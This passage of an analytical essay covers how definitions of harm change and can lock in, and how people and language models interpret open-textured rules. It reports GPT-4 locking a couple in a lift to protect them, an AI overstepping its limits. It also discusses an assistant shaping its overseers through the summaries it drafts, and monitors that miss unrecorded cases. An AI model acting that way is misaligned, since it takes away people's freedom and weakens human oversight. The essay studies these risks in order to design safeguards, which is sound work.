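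Lock-in might not need a dictator either. MacAskill suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations who do not simply inherit their parents' views. If people could choose the preferences of the beings they create, they might pass on current moral norms and lose that source of change. MacAskill also writes, in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that if the world converged on one value system, there would be much less pressure on that system to change.

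### What a definition from 1950 would have enforced

In 1950, English law generally held that a husband could not rape his wife. The rule came from the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, who thought a wife consented by marrying and could not withdraw her consent. In *R v R* (1991), the House of Lords upheld a man's conviction for trying to rape his wife, from whom he had separated. According to E-lawresources' summary, Lord Keith accepted that lawyers had generally regarded Hale's rule as accurate, but said the common law could evolve and the status of married women had changed out of all recognition.

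The statutes had seemed to support Hale. Statewatch's *UK: Rape in marriage* (1992) explains that Acts of 1956 and 1976 referred to "unlawful" sexual intercourse, which courts took to mean sex outside marriage. The judges could reach a different result in 1991 even though Parliament had not changed the wording. A programmer who had formalized the earlier understanding would have written something like this:

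```
rape(a, b)  =  intercourse(a, b)  and  not consents(b)  and  not married(a, b)
```

This formula gives the 1950 answer in every later year, because the word that the judges reinterpreted is no longer in it.

Sexual harassment is a different kind of case, since people lacked a category for it. The phrase dates from the mid-1970s. Lin Farley, teaching a course on women and work at Cornell, noticed that every woman in her class had left or lost a job because of men's behaviour. In 1974 a US court dismissed the claim of Paulette Barnes, a payroll clerk who had lost her job after refusing her supervisor's advances. The court reasoned that he had punished her for refusing an affair, not for being a woman. She won on appeal in 1977. The Supreme Court recognised claims about a hostile working environment in 1986, and ruled in 1993 that victims need not show psychological injury.

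Suppose a program had been checking workplaces since 1950 only for physical injuries and unpaid wages. It would have classified what happened to Barnes as harmless, and nothing in its records would have suggested a mistake. Farley learned about the problem by listening to women describe their jobs in their own words.

A more general definition, such as "leaves someone worse off than the baseline", might have done better, but somebody in 1950 would still have had to supply the baseline and the utilities. If the baseline for a wife was marriage under the law of the time, it did not include being able to refuse sex. A frozen definition could also have been too broad. Sex between men was a crime in England in 1950, and many people would have listed it as a harm.

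These examples may make freezing look worse than it is, because most people now approve of the changes. We judge past changes by standards that those changes helped to produce, so history would probably look like progress to us even if some of it wasn't. Each change therefore needs an independent argument that it was an improvement. There are good independent arguments that a wife can refuse sex, so this bias gives us no reason to doubt that the law on marital rape improved.

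### When a concept of harm expands

In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) reports that psychology's concepts of harm have been broadening for decades. They expand horizontally when they start to cover new kinds of behaviour, and vertically when they start to cover milder behaviour. In the 1970s, psychologists used "bullying" for intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker child. The word later spread horizontally to workplaces, shunning and the internet. It spread vertically to unintentional or one-off acts, and to acts against people of equal or greater power.

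Haslam, Tse and De Deyne (2021), in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*, explain that broadening a concept has benefits and drawbacks. Calling negligent parenting "abuse" identifies a problem that people used to ignore. But broad concepts may also make people too sensitive to minor harms, trivialise serious ones and restrict what people can say. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two popular explanations of the trend toward broader concepts. One, often associated with the left, is that people have become more concerned for others, and the other, often associated with the right, is that they have become more fragile.

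The evidence for the trend is good but not uniform. Haslam and his co-authors cite an analysis of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, in which words such as "bullying", "harassment" and "trauma" became more frequent and some of the concepts broadened. They also cite an analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people using successive editions of the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders. It found that diagnostic criteria did not loosen overall between 1980 and 2013, although those for some conditions, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, did expand.

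Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, doubts that broadening a word's meaning does much to help or hinder communication, because speakers can always add detail. They can say, for example, that a remark was slightly racist or that harassment happened on the street. Kitsik thinks disputes over broader meanings make more sense as disputes about which problems should get a community's attention and money. This explains why neither political side is consistently for or against broadening. Some progressives welcome a broad use of "safety" and object to a broad use of "cancelled", while conservatives often do the reverse.

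Kitsik's point about flexible language doesn't apply to software that acts on a yes-or-no answer. If a platform suspends every account that its program classifies as bullying, and the definition is widened to include a single thoughtless remark, that remark would bring the same penalty as a year of threats. The platform could use several categories with different penalties, but someone would have to design them.

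If a definition isn't frozen, somebody has to judge which changes in usage to accept. A definition that followed usage automatically would have picked up workplace bullying, but it would also pick up any expansion that turns out to be a mistake. If "trauma" came to include reading anything distressing, the savings assistant could not tell a customer that her money will run out when she is 80.

### The specification trap

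*The Specification Trap*, which Austin Spizzirri wrote in December 2025 and revised in April 2026, combines three philosophical problems into an argument against fixed specifications of values:

- The is-ought gap. David Hume observed that facts alone never entail what anyone ought to do. A customer may accept the assistant's suggestion because she agrees with it, because she misunderstood it or because she wants to end the conversation, and the bank's records look the same in each case.
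- Value pluralism. If values have no common measure, as Berlin held, there are no correct weights to discover.
- The extended frame problem. The original frame problem concerns how a reasoning system works out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. Spizzirri extends it to values, because an AI system's own operation can make a fixed statement of them obsolete.

The trap is supposed to take effect at closure, when a specification stops updating from the process it governs. Spizzirri also claims that the three problems compound, because the known remedy for each depends on something that another denies:

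| Remedy | Why Spizzirri thinks it fails |
|---|---|
| Learn values from richer data about behaviour | People's values conflict, so the data do too |
| Keep several objectives instead of one | The system's operation changes what the objectives mean |
| Keep collecting new data | People express the new data in old concepts |

This shows that each remedy is limited, but not that the remedies undermine one another. Richer data, for example, only reveal the conflict between people's values and do not increase it. The last row is also doubtful. People often describe an experience before it has a name, as the women in Farley's class did, and they can do so in data too if the form lets them. Spizzirri himself says that the argument does not prove that every closed approach must fail.

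Of the three problems, only the extended frame problem is specifically about closure. It closely resembles open texture, but the system itself also helps to produce the new cases. The is-ought gap and the need to choose when values conflict apply equally to a definition that somebody revises every week, and Spizzirri accepts that an open specification would solve neither. They still give a reason to doubt that the definition was right when somebody froze it. Together, the three problems make a reasonable case for keeping the ability to revise, though the case rests on ordinary uncertainty and change, not on a special interaction between them.

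They matter even less for a rule that people decide to adopt. If a regulator votes to forbid false figures, nobody has inferred the rule from data about behaviour, so the first and last rows of the table don't apply.

Incommensurable values do not rule out a fixed list of prohibitions either, because a list does not have to weigh anything:

```
allowed(action)  =  the action breaks none of the prohibitions P1, P2, ..., Pn
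```

Spizzirri's example is a system for moderating online content, which has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. No set of weights settles every conflict between these values without sacrificing something important. But the system needs no weights to forbid users from publishing a stranger's home address. Whoever writes that rule gives up a little free expression for safety, and can do so without knowing how to weigh the two in every other case.

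A list of rules can't settle what to do when it forbids every option. This never happens if the rules only prohibit actions, because doing nothing satisfies them all. But suppose the bank's assistant must never reveal one customer's affairs to another, and must also never stay silent about suspected fraud. If one customer seems to be stealing from his mother, who uses the same bank, every option breaks a rule. The bank then has to rank the two rules, which is a choice between values, though a much smaller one than ranking all possible outcomes. When the rules allow several actions, the bank also needs another way to choose among them, such as letting the customer decide.

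Spizzirri thinks closed specifications are often adequate for limited tools that people monitor, and he is mainly concerned about autonomous systems. He distinguishes four things that can be closed: the system's parameters, its objective, human oversight, and the concepts it uses to interpret values. He counts a system as closed if its objective and concepts are both fixed, even if the system is regularly replaced.

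That is not a good test for lock-in, though it may be the right test for whether a system shares people's values as they develop. Suppose the bank replaces its definition every January after reading a year of complaints. The system is closed for the rest of the year, yet nobody's values are locked in, because the people outside it can still change their minds and act on the change. The closure that matters for lock-in is the end of effective oversight. A system that revised its own concepts without oversight could end up with values that nobody could reverse.

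### When people and models learn from each other

The third step towards lock-in was that a definition shapes the data people use to judge it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a related process in language models. Models learn opinions from people and repeat them to other people, whose opinions later models learn. The researchers suggest that this loop can entrench a false belief in a whole population.

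In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown number. Each user takes her own measurements and also consults the AI, which combines what it has learned from everyone. The users treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own earlier opinions a second time when the AI repeats them. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives each user's opinion and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI's, where 1 means as much as one's own. An opinion that goes from the AI to all the users and back comes back multiplied by:

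```
(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂
```

The group reaches the true number with probability 1 if the multiplier is 1 or less, and with probability 0 if it is above 1, because repeated old opinions then build up faster than new evidence can correct them. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough for lock-in. In a test with the multiplier at 1.1, every run settled on a false number.

The result depends heavily on how the weights change with the size of the group. If the AI averaged its users' opinions, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the multiplier would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as groups get larger. The model also concerns questions with a true answer, which disputes about harm may not have.

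Qiu and colleagues then ran simulations with 100 agents and an "authority", all played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The agents started with opinions taken from Reddit on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted the authority, which had read all their opinions. On a scale from 0 to 1, opinions on every topic converged near 0.1 or 0.9. In one simulation, about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds.

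This shows that such a loop can produce convergence, but not that people would behave the same way. The researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority and gave them no outside evidence.

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Diversity fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other factors, all six estimates of the effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

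The researchers call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The study also measured which concepts people mention, not what they believe about them. Users could write about fewer subjects while disagreeing about them more. The study therefore makes the loop plausible but doesn't show that anyone's values have been locked in.

The loop needs an AI that keeps learning from its users. An AI that learned nothing from them would have a λ₁ of zero, and in this model there would be no lock-in, although the model doesn't cover an AI that keeps repeating a fixed mistake. A definition that the bank re-estimated every month from customers' feedback could therefore carry a greater risk of lock-in than a frozen one. Qiu and colleagues say that current training methods treat human feedback as something the AI cannot influence. But the savings assistant talks to its customers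 every month, and may well affect what they are willing to call harm.

### The case for entrenchment

Legislators sometimes make a rule hard to change. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The usual justification is that a temporary majority should not be able to take away the rights of a minority. A definition of harm that is hard to change can protect minorities in the same way. Suppose a bank's messages terrify a few anxious customers, but most customers would accept the messages because the bank shares the extra profit with them. The anxious customers then have good reason to want a definition that a simple majority cannot amend.

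Companies also have an interest in loosening their own definitions. Suppose the bank forbids messages that "exploit a customer's fears", and a competitor without this rule attracts more savings. The bank's managers might narrow the rule to "severe fears", then to "fears that a doctor has diagnosed". Each change might look reasonable when they make it, and customers are unlikely to notice. A regulator that writes the definition could face similar pressure from the industry it supervises.

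Another threat is that the system influences the people who oversee it. If the assistant drafts the summary of complaints that a review committee reads, it can affect the committee's decision without anyone planning it. *The Specification Trap* acknowledges that an open revision process could be manipulated, but argues that people can manage this risk by observing the process and intervening. That is least likely to work when the system has already influenced the observers, who may think they changed their own minds. The monitoring regime could also become closed, which Spizzirri leaves as an unsolved design problem.

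Revision can also be unfair to people who acted before it. The husband in *R v R* acted in 1989, two years before the House of Lords ruled that his supposed immunity did not exist. Few people will sympathise with him, but companies and customers sometimes have a legitimate interest in knowing the rules before they act.

These are good arguments for making some definitions hard to change, but not impossible to change, because entrenchment protects bad rules as effectively as good ones. The US Constitution also barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves.

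### A narrow floor or a full account

How dangerous it is to freeze a definition depends on how much the definition tries to settle. A full account of harm sorts every action into harmful and harmless. A floor forbids a few things and says nothing about the rest. The bank's floor might be:

- State no false figures.
- Move no money without the customer's agreement.
- Impose no penalty on a customer for refusing.

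| | Frozen floor | Frozen full account |
|---|---|---|
| A new kind of harm appears | People can forbid it by another rule | The system classifies it as harmless and acts accordingly |
| People's values change | Most of the change concerns matters the floor leaves open | Every change conflicts with some existing verdict |
| An item turns out to be a mistake | The system goes on forbidding something harmless | The system goes on forbidding something harmless or permitting something harmful |

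The advantage of the floor depends on how people use it. If the bank advertises every message that passes as "proven harmless", it is treating the floor as a full account. The bank could then use the false-figure rule to excuse the passages about poverty.

An item in the floor is safer to freeze if people with very different conceptions of harm all support it and could tolerate it if it turned out to be wrong. Hart thought a rule against killing was suitable for fixing in advance for much the same reason. The ban on false figures does well on this test, since hardly anyone needs false figures from a bank, and a customer who wanted some for a novel could get them elsewhere. The length of the floor is a worse test, since a list of three prohibitions from 1950 could easily have included sex between men.

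The words in a floor still have open texture. For example, when a customer's software agent approves a transfer, it is unclear whether the customer has agreed to it. Even this floor therefore needs someone who can rule on new cases, and freezing it completely would remove that authority.

Another possibility is to make prohibitions easy to add and hard to remove. This protects customers against a bank that wants to loosen its rules, and it would have allowed people to add a prohibition on sexual harassment. But each time concept creep broadened a prohibition, the change would be hard to reverse, and after enough of these changes the assistant could not say anything useful about old age. A high barrier to removal is easier to justify for the floor than for everything added later.

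### Who should hold the power to amend

The assistant should have no vote on its own definition and no control over the evidence others use to revise it. The bank knows most about how the assistant works, so it should be able to propose amendments, but its profits give it too strong an interest to decide on them alone. Customers are better placed to report harm, though some of their opinions will have come from the assistant.

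A public body seems the best choice, if the people it affects can hold it to account and its members do not depend on the bank for their posts or their information. It should hear directly from customers, including some who have never used the assistant, so that it can compare users' judgements with ones the assistant has not influenced. It could require a supermajority, or the consent of the group the rule protects, for changes to the floor. A court could rule on what words such as "agreement" mean in cases nobody foresaw.

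The body also needs practical control over the software. If the bank's programs accept only definitions signed with a key that the bank has lost, the regulator can vote for a new definition, but the programs will keep using the old one. The constitution that MacAskill imagines would have the same problem on a far larger scale if the AI system that enforced it also commanded the police. One safeguard is to give a definition an expiry date, so that somebody has to renew it. Forethought's *better futures* includes "explicitly temporary commitments" among the ways to keep options open.

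Different countries could also keep different definitions, so people could still compare them, which customers can't do when every bank uses the same one. But some people would live under worse definitions than others, and companies might move to wherever the definition was weakest. A shared minimum standard that each country could add its own rules to would reduce both problems, though the countries would have to agree on the minimum and on who could change it.

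## Rules left in ordinary language: how consistently people and language models apply them

The bank could also adopt the rule "Do not harm or manipulate customers" without defining its terms, and have an interpreter, either a person or a language model, decide whether each message the savings assistant proposes breaks it. Courts treat negligence in much this way when they ask whether someone took due care. Under such a rule, nobody would need the power to amend a definition, but the decisions would depend heavily on the interpreter.

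The rule protects customers only if the interpreter's decisions are fairly stable. Two interpreters should usually reach the same decision about the same message, and rewording the question should not change either interpreter's decision. Researchers have tested this consistency in people, using simple words and rules, and in language models, using the longer documents that AI companies write for those models.

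### Which things are vehicles

In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) tested how people apply the word "vehicle" from Hart's park rule. He asked 96 American judges, 232 law students and 201 members of the public about 25 things, including a car, a wooden canoe, a pair of crutches and a memorial truck like Fuller's. Some participants said whether each thing was a vehicle. Others used a dictionary definition, and a third group used data on how news sites use the word. For the last two groups, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with the invented word "ailac" so that they couldn't rely on what they already knew.

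Judges, students and members of the public gave very similar answers when they relied on their ordinary understanding. Every judge counted a bus as a vehicle, and only 8% counted crutches, but all three groups split roughly in half over a canoe. This fits Hart's picture of a core and a penumbra, and suggests that legal training does little to shrink the penumbra.

People who were given a definition still disagreed, but about different cases. The dictionary described a vehicle as "a means of carrying or transporting something". Nearly all the judges who used it counted a canoe as a vehicle, but about a third also counted crutches. Judges who used the news data made the opposite mistake, and about four in five said an aeroplane was not a vehicle. Tobia explains that such data mostly show how people write about typical examples, which for "vehicle" means cars.

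Tobia also calculated how often people who relied only on the dictionary or only on the news data would go against ordinary judgement. The rate was usually between 20% and 35%, depending on the group and on how large a majority he required. A further experiment, with 2,835 people and ten terms such as "weapon" and "furniture", found large differences. Lee and Mouritsen, who had recommended using such language data in legal interpretation, reply in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021) that Tobia misstates their views, but they accept that his criticisms show the method needs refining.

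Tobia has since studied how people read whole rules. He, Slocum and Nourse gave scenarios to 4,500 people and a sample of law students to find out which of the courts' traditional rules of thumb for reading statutes match ordinary understanding. *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* uses experiments to defend a Supreme Court decision that the ban on sex discrimination covers discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity.

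"Vehicle" is easier to apply than "harm" or "manipulation", because people rarely have a moral stake in whether a canoe is a vehicle. Even the trained annotators for *CogManip* sometimes disagreed widely about manipulation.

### When the wording and the purpose conflict

Deciding whether a word applies doesn't always settle whether someone broke a rule, as Fuller's sleeping passenger showed. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, ran four studies of such conflicts with volunteers they recruited through social media. In the first, 272 people read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had run around barking. The owner's purpose was to stop customers being bothered. Each participant judged four of eight cases, including these:

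| What the customer brought | Share who said this broke the rule |
|---|---|
| A badly behaved dog | 96% |
| A quiet dog, easily mistaken for a toy | 90% |
| A guide dog | 48% |
| A stuffed dead dog | 44% |
| A robot dog | 27% |
| A cat | 23% |
| A goldfish | 7% |

People were nearly certain that the guide dog was a dog, but they split almost evenly on whether the rule applied to it.

The second study had 200 participants and used four rules, including bans on wearing shoes in a house and sleeping in a station. Participants had an estimated 62% chance of calling an act a violation when it broke a rule's wording but not its purpose, as with clean new shoes. The chance was 22% when the act defeated the purpose without breaking the wording, as with muddy bare feet. So people gave more weight to the wording, as Schauer thinks officials sometimes should. The park rule was an exception, probably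 because participants saw the toy car in that scenario as a toy and not a car.

In the third study, 175 people considered 24 borderline cases. In one, a law banned sending text messages while driving, and a driver crashed after dictating a text message to his phone. Only about ten people judged whether the rule was broken in each case, so the results for individual cases are rough, but agreement varied widely. Everyone gave one speed-limit case the highest violation score, while scores for a littering case were spread almost as widely as the seven-point scale allowed.

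The fourth study, with 364 people, gives the most reason to doubt that people's answers are stable, because their ratings of whether someone broke a rule differed depending on whether they were also asked about moral blame. Half the participants judged whether the person broke the rule, and some of them also judged whether the person broke its wording. On average, this half gave 3.46 out of 7 to cases that broke only the rule's wording and 3.54 to cases that defeated only its purpose. The other half also judged whether the person was morally blameworthy, and they gave an average of 4.58 to the wording cases and 3.45 to the purpose cases.

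Struchiner and his co-authors suggest that people who can express their moral view separately feel freer to apply the rule as written. They found the same pattern among participants with legal training, but the effect of the extra question was not statistically significant in that smaller group. The bank should still be careful with its review form, because asking reviewers whether the assistant was to blame, as well as whether it harmed the customer, may change their answers about harm even though the messages and the rule are the same.

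### Finding the open-textured words in a statute

Some researchers want to turn statutes into code that a computer can apply. They can encode a speed limit of 100 km/h but not a duty to drive safely, so they first have to find the words that need interpretation. *The challenge of open-texture in law* (Guitton, Tamo-Larrieux and colleagues, 2024) calls all such words open-textured, whether they are ambiguous, vague, underspecified or essentially contested. This definition is much broader than Waismann's and groups together obstacles that need different remedies, but it suits the paper's purpose because any of them can stop a programmer from encoding a clause.

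Guitton and his co-authors compare open texture to a lever that different forces can tip, including the wording itself and people who challenge or settle a meaning. How easily the lever tips depends on the merit of the challenge and on how much society cares about the issue. A word can therefore seem settled until somebody has a reason to dispute it. In Texas, for example, a woman who was 34 weeks pregnant challenged a ticket for driving alone in a carpool lane, arguing that her unborn child counted as a second person.

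Their experiment tested only the wording. Twenty law students at Maastricht University worked in ten pairs on extracts from two EU data protection laws, the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. They looked for open-textured words with the help of four questions, such as whether a word was value-laden or lacked a single numerical threshold. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

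```
kappa  =  (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)
```

Kappa is 1 if two people always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. When the students worked alone, the average kappa was 0.24. Each student then reviewed the words the other had flagged and said which to accept, and the average rose to 0.70.

Guitton and colleagues conclude that legal scholars can agree on which words are open-textured. That seems fair for people who can confer, but the lower figure is a better guide to interpreters who work separately. Some of the improvement may have come from students accepting a partner's suggestion because they saw no strong reason to reject it.

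The students also rated how open-textured each word was, from 1 to 5. When both members of a pair had flagged the same word in the first round, their ratings differed by 1.1 on average. Ratings chosen at random, with each number equally likely, would differ by 1.6 on average. The researchers count the students' ratings as agreeing, which is a generous interpretation given the five-point scale.

It is hard to say how much of a law needs interpretation. Open-textured words appeared in 59.9% of the clauses based on a word list from four readers, and in 65.9% based on the list from the twenty students. For the General Data Protection Regulation, the share was 48% if both members of a pair had to flag a word independently, but 74.8% if one person was enough. The researchers chose these laws expecting many open-textured words, so the laws are not typical. *Identifying open-texture in regulations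 using LLMs* (Guitton, Gubelmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models to find such words.

### Language models as interpreters

AI companies already rely on models to interpret rules. In constitutional AI, a method introduced by Anthropic, developers write a list of principles in ordinary English. A model criticises and revises answers using a randomly chosen principle, and later judges which of two answers fits a principle better. The developers train the final model on these revisions and judgements.

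*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) quotes principles from the original version of this method. One forbids answers that "encourage or support illegal, violent, or unethical behavior", and another favors answers that are "less risky for humanity in the long run". Neither defines "unethical" or "risky". Similarly, a model told to "minimize harm" might count only physical injury in one case and include damage to feelings or reputation in the next. Training on both judgements would teach two different rules.

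In one of their examples, GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A couple who seemed unaware of a deadly epidemic and a government lockdown asked to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe, then later released them because keeping them there might do more harm than good. The same law could justify both decisions. This was a single conversation with an old model, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

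Courts limit such swings by following precedent, ranking some laws above others and letting people appeal. He and colleagues argue that constitutional AI has had no comparable safeguards, and they test two. The first rewrites a rule until a panel of interpreters disagrees about it less, much as a legislature might amend an unclear statute. The second leaves the rule unchanged but tells the interpreters how to read it, as a court might tell judges to follow the ordinary meaning of the words. On 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, both methods made the panel's judgements significantly more consistent.

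However, rewriting a rule can produce agreement merely by narrowing what the rule covers. If "minimize harm" became "avoid physical injury", the panel would probably agree more often, but the rule would no longer protect the bank's customer from a year of dread. Whoever rewrote it would have chosen a conception of harm, possibly without noticing.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, used language models to write more than 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a user wants to tell a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs, and asks for no caveats. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and their answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of them. The requests were designed to be difficult, so this result doesn't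 measure how often models disagree in everyday use.

The researchers then tested five OpenAI models against the company's Model Spec, a published document that combines general principles with specific rules. Three other judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the whole document and decided whether each answer complied. (One of these judges, o3, was also among the five models being tested.) A majority vote gave these results for samples of 1,000 requests:

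| Sample | All five answers passed | All five answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Requests on which all twelve models strongly disagreed | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Requests on which OpenAI's models strongly disagreed | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that when five very different answers all fail, the document is likely to be contradictory or unclear, since at least one answer should have been acceptable. Their reading of the cases supports this, although all five could also fail because training gave the models the same flaw. They also found the opposite problem, in which very different answers all passed because the document gave no reason to prefer one.

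The judges did not agree very well. Any two of them reached the same verdict about 70% of the time, but chance alone would have produced agreement nearly half the time. Their kappa, in a version for more than two judges, was 0.42. The results therefore depended heavily on how many judges had to find a problem before an answer failed. Among the requests that divided OpenAI's models most, using the same document and answers, all five answers failed in 9.7% of cases if a majority was required, but in 49.4% if one judge was enough.

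### Agreement and accuracy

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may apply rules more consistently. Greater consistency would not show that they apply the rules correctly, because an interpreter that approved every message would be perfectly consistent but useless to customers.

More agreement can even come with less accuracy. Suppose that each message has a correct verdict, and that each of three judges gets it right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will often disagree, but a majority vote will correct some of the mistakes. If they all make the same mistakes, they will never disagree and the vote will correct nothing:

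```
Independent mistakes:   two judges agree     0.8² + 0.2²              =  68%
                        majority is right    0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2    =  89.6%

Identical mistakes:     two judges agree                                100%
                        majority is right                                80%
```

The judges in Tobia's experiment who said that an aeroplane was not a vehicle mostly agreed with one another because they all had the same misleading data. A panel of English judges in 1950 would probably have agreed that a husband could not rape his wife. Language models can share biases too. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. If the bank used three models from one company, they might agree mainly because the company had trained them similarly.

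Researchers can measure agreement just by comparing verdicts, but to measure accuracy they need to know which verdicts are right. Tobia could use ordinary people's judgements of what counts as a "vehicle" because he was studying ordinary meaning. A majority can be wrong about what counts as harm, however. The bank could compare the interpreter's decisions with customers' complaints and outsiders' opinions, but these would only be evidence about harm, and some of that evidence would conflict.

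### What the bank gains and gives up

The main advantage of leaving a term like "harm" undefined is that interpreters can apply it to new cases. If the savings assistant starts influencing a customer's software agent instead of the customer, an interpreter can consider whether that is manipulation, even if the bank didn't foresee it when writing the rule. The interpreter may answer wrongly, but someone applying a fixed list would not have considered the question.

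Disagreement between interpreters is also useful. Zhang and colleagues use it to find passages that need clearer definitions or more examples. The bank could send only the messages that all its interpreters approve and refer the rest to staff. This would catch many debatable messages, but not those that every interpreter wrongly approves.

In return, the bank no longer has a fixed condition to prove. A verifier could still prove that the assistant never sends a message without the interpreter's approval, and engineers can combine such a proof with other limits. But the verifier couldn't prove that the approved messages are harmless. Testing the interpreter would not provide that assurance either, especially if the assistant has learned which wordings get approved.

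Customers are also worse off, because two people who receive the same message may get different verdicts, and neither can work out beforehand what the rule allows. The bank can also change what the rule allows without changing its wording. If it replaces the model that interprets the rule with a newer one, messages that used to count as manipulation may become acceptable, and customers would have no new wording to object to.

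## Partial definitions with limits, safety margins and revision

The bank can give its verifier a fixed condition again by defining only part of what people mean by harm and deciding beforehand what to do about the rest. Engineers and lawyers have several ways of doing this.

### Stating where the definition applies

A bounded definition comes with a domain, which is a description of the cases it is meant for. Inside the domain the system works normally. Outside it, the system stops or switches to something simpler. The verifier proves:

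```
for every run r:   if r stays inside the domain, then r satisfies the specification
```

A partial definition doesn't cover situations outside its domain, so the system also needs a monitor that detects when it has left that domain. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car whose specification applies to a listed set of traffic scenarios. While the car is driving, monitors check whether the assumptions behind those scenarios still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't. The backup has a shorter specification and relies on weaker assumptions about the road.

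The bank might limit its definition of manipulation to adult customers who read the savings assistant's messages themselves. Its monitor can check a customer's age, but it records only that a message was opened. If a customer installs a software agent to read her messages, the definition no longer covers her case, but the monitor's records still look normal. A monitor can detect an unusual value of something it records, such as a £50,000 transfer, but not a feature that nobody thought to record. New kinds of case often differ from old ones in such unrecorded features.

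Some researchers hope that software can learn to recognise unfamiliar cases. In a forum discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one participant argued that an ordinary neural network often relies too heavily on one pattern in its training data. A network trained to distinguish types of tank, for example, may instead learn to distinguish night from day. A program that kept track of every plausible pattern might detect when the patterns gave different answers for a new picture. Another participant replied that such a program would contain the same misleading patterns if it started from the same assumptions as the network. The first participant did not claim that the method would solve the problem in practice.

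Stopping can also be dangerous. A car can't simply stop on a motorway, and an assistant that goes silent may fail to warn a customer about fraud. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by a co-author of the 2024 paper, describes a design that reduces this problem. Engineers prove only that the main system stays in states from which a simple backup can recover, which requires looking just a few steps ahead. This works well for money, since the bank could make every transfer reversible for 30 days, but it is much less clear what recovering from a year of dread would involve.

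### Forbidding more than necessary

A conservative approximation replaces harm with a wider condition that a program can measure. Suppose customers ask the bank's assistant to carry out 1,000 transactions, and a careful review finds that 30 of them would be harmful, mostly because a fraudster is behind the request. The bank blocks any request to move more than half of a customer's savings, with this result:

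| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Harmless | 90 | 880 | 970 |
| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

No harmful request gets through, but the bank refuses 90 of the 970 harmless ones, or 9.3%. Whether that is acceptable depends on how refusals affect customers. Most would spend ten minutes phoning the bank, but someone buying a house that afternoon might lose it.

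The verifier can prove that the assistant never carries out a request that meets the condition, but it can't prove that every harmful request meets the condition. The only evidence for that is 30 cases, and a condition that missed one harmful request in ten would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The evidence also goes out of date once fraudsters learn the rule and tell their victims to move 49% of their savings.

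Someone with a different conception of harm may find harmful requests among the 880 that the bank allowed. The bank could widen the condition to cover those too, but it would then refuse more harmless requests, and at some point the refusals would do more damage than they prevented. Conservative approximation works best when doing less is always safer, which was not true in the medical examples.

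It also helps to have a reason to expect full coverage, beyond a clean record on past cases. The reply to critics gives an example from biology. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, scientists would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing would let the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. The reply acknowledges that this condition would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too, and that the scheme is beyond current capabilities. But the condition is based on how infection works, so it could cover viruses that nobody has seen. It covers only infection, so it would miss toxins, which can kill people without infecting them.

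### Keeping several definitions at once

A bank that can't decide on one definition can keep several and give each a probability. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors explain the idea with a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee goes by the average opinion, it may overrule the member who is right. Going by the member who predicts the most harm would always be safe, but a single far-fetched theory could then block everything. So the committee drops the theories that the evidence has made implausible and goes by the most pessimistic of the rest.

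Suppose a panel has labelled some of the bank's past messages as harmful or harmless. The bank's software considers four theories of what the panel counts as harm, which were equally likely at the start:

| What counts as harm | Probability after the evidence | Running total | Chance that the next message is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial loss | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1% |
| Loss or false statements | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2% |
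| Loss, false statements or distress | 0.15 | 0.95 | 30% |
| Any appeal to emotion | 0.05 | 1.00 | 90% |

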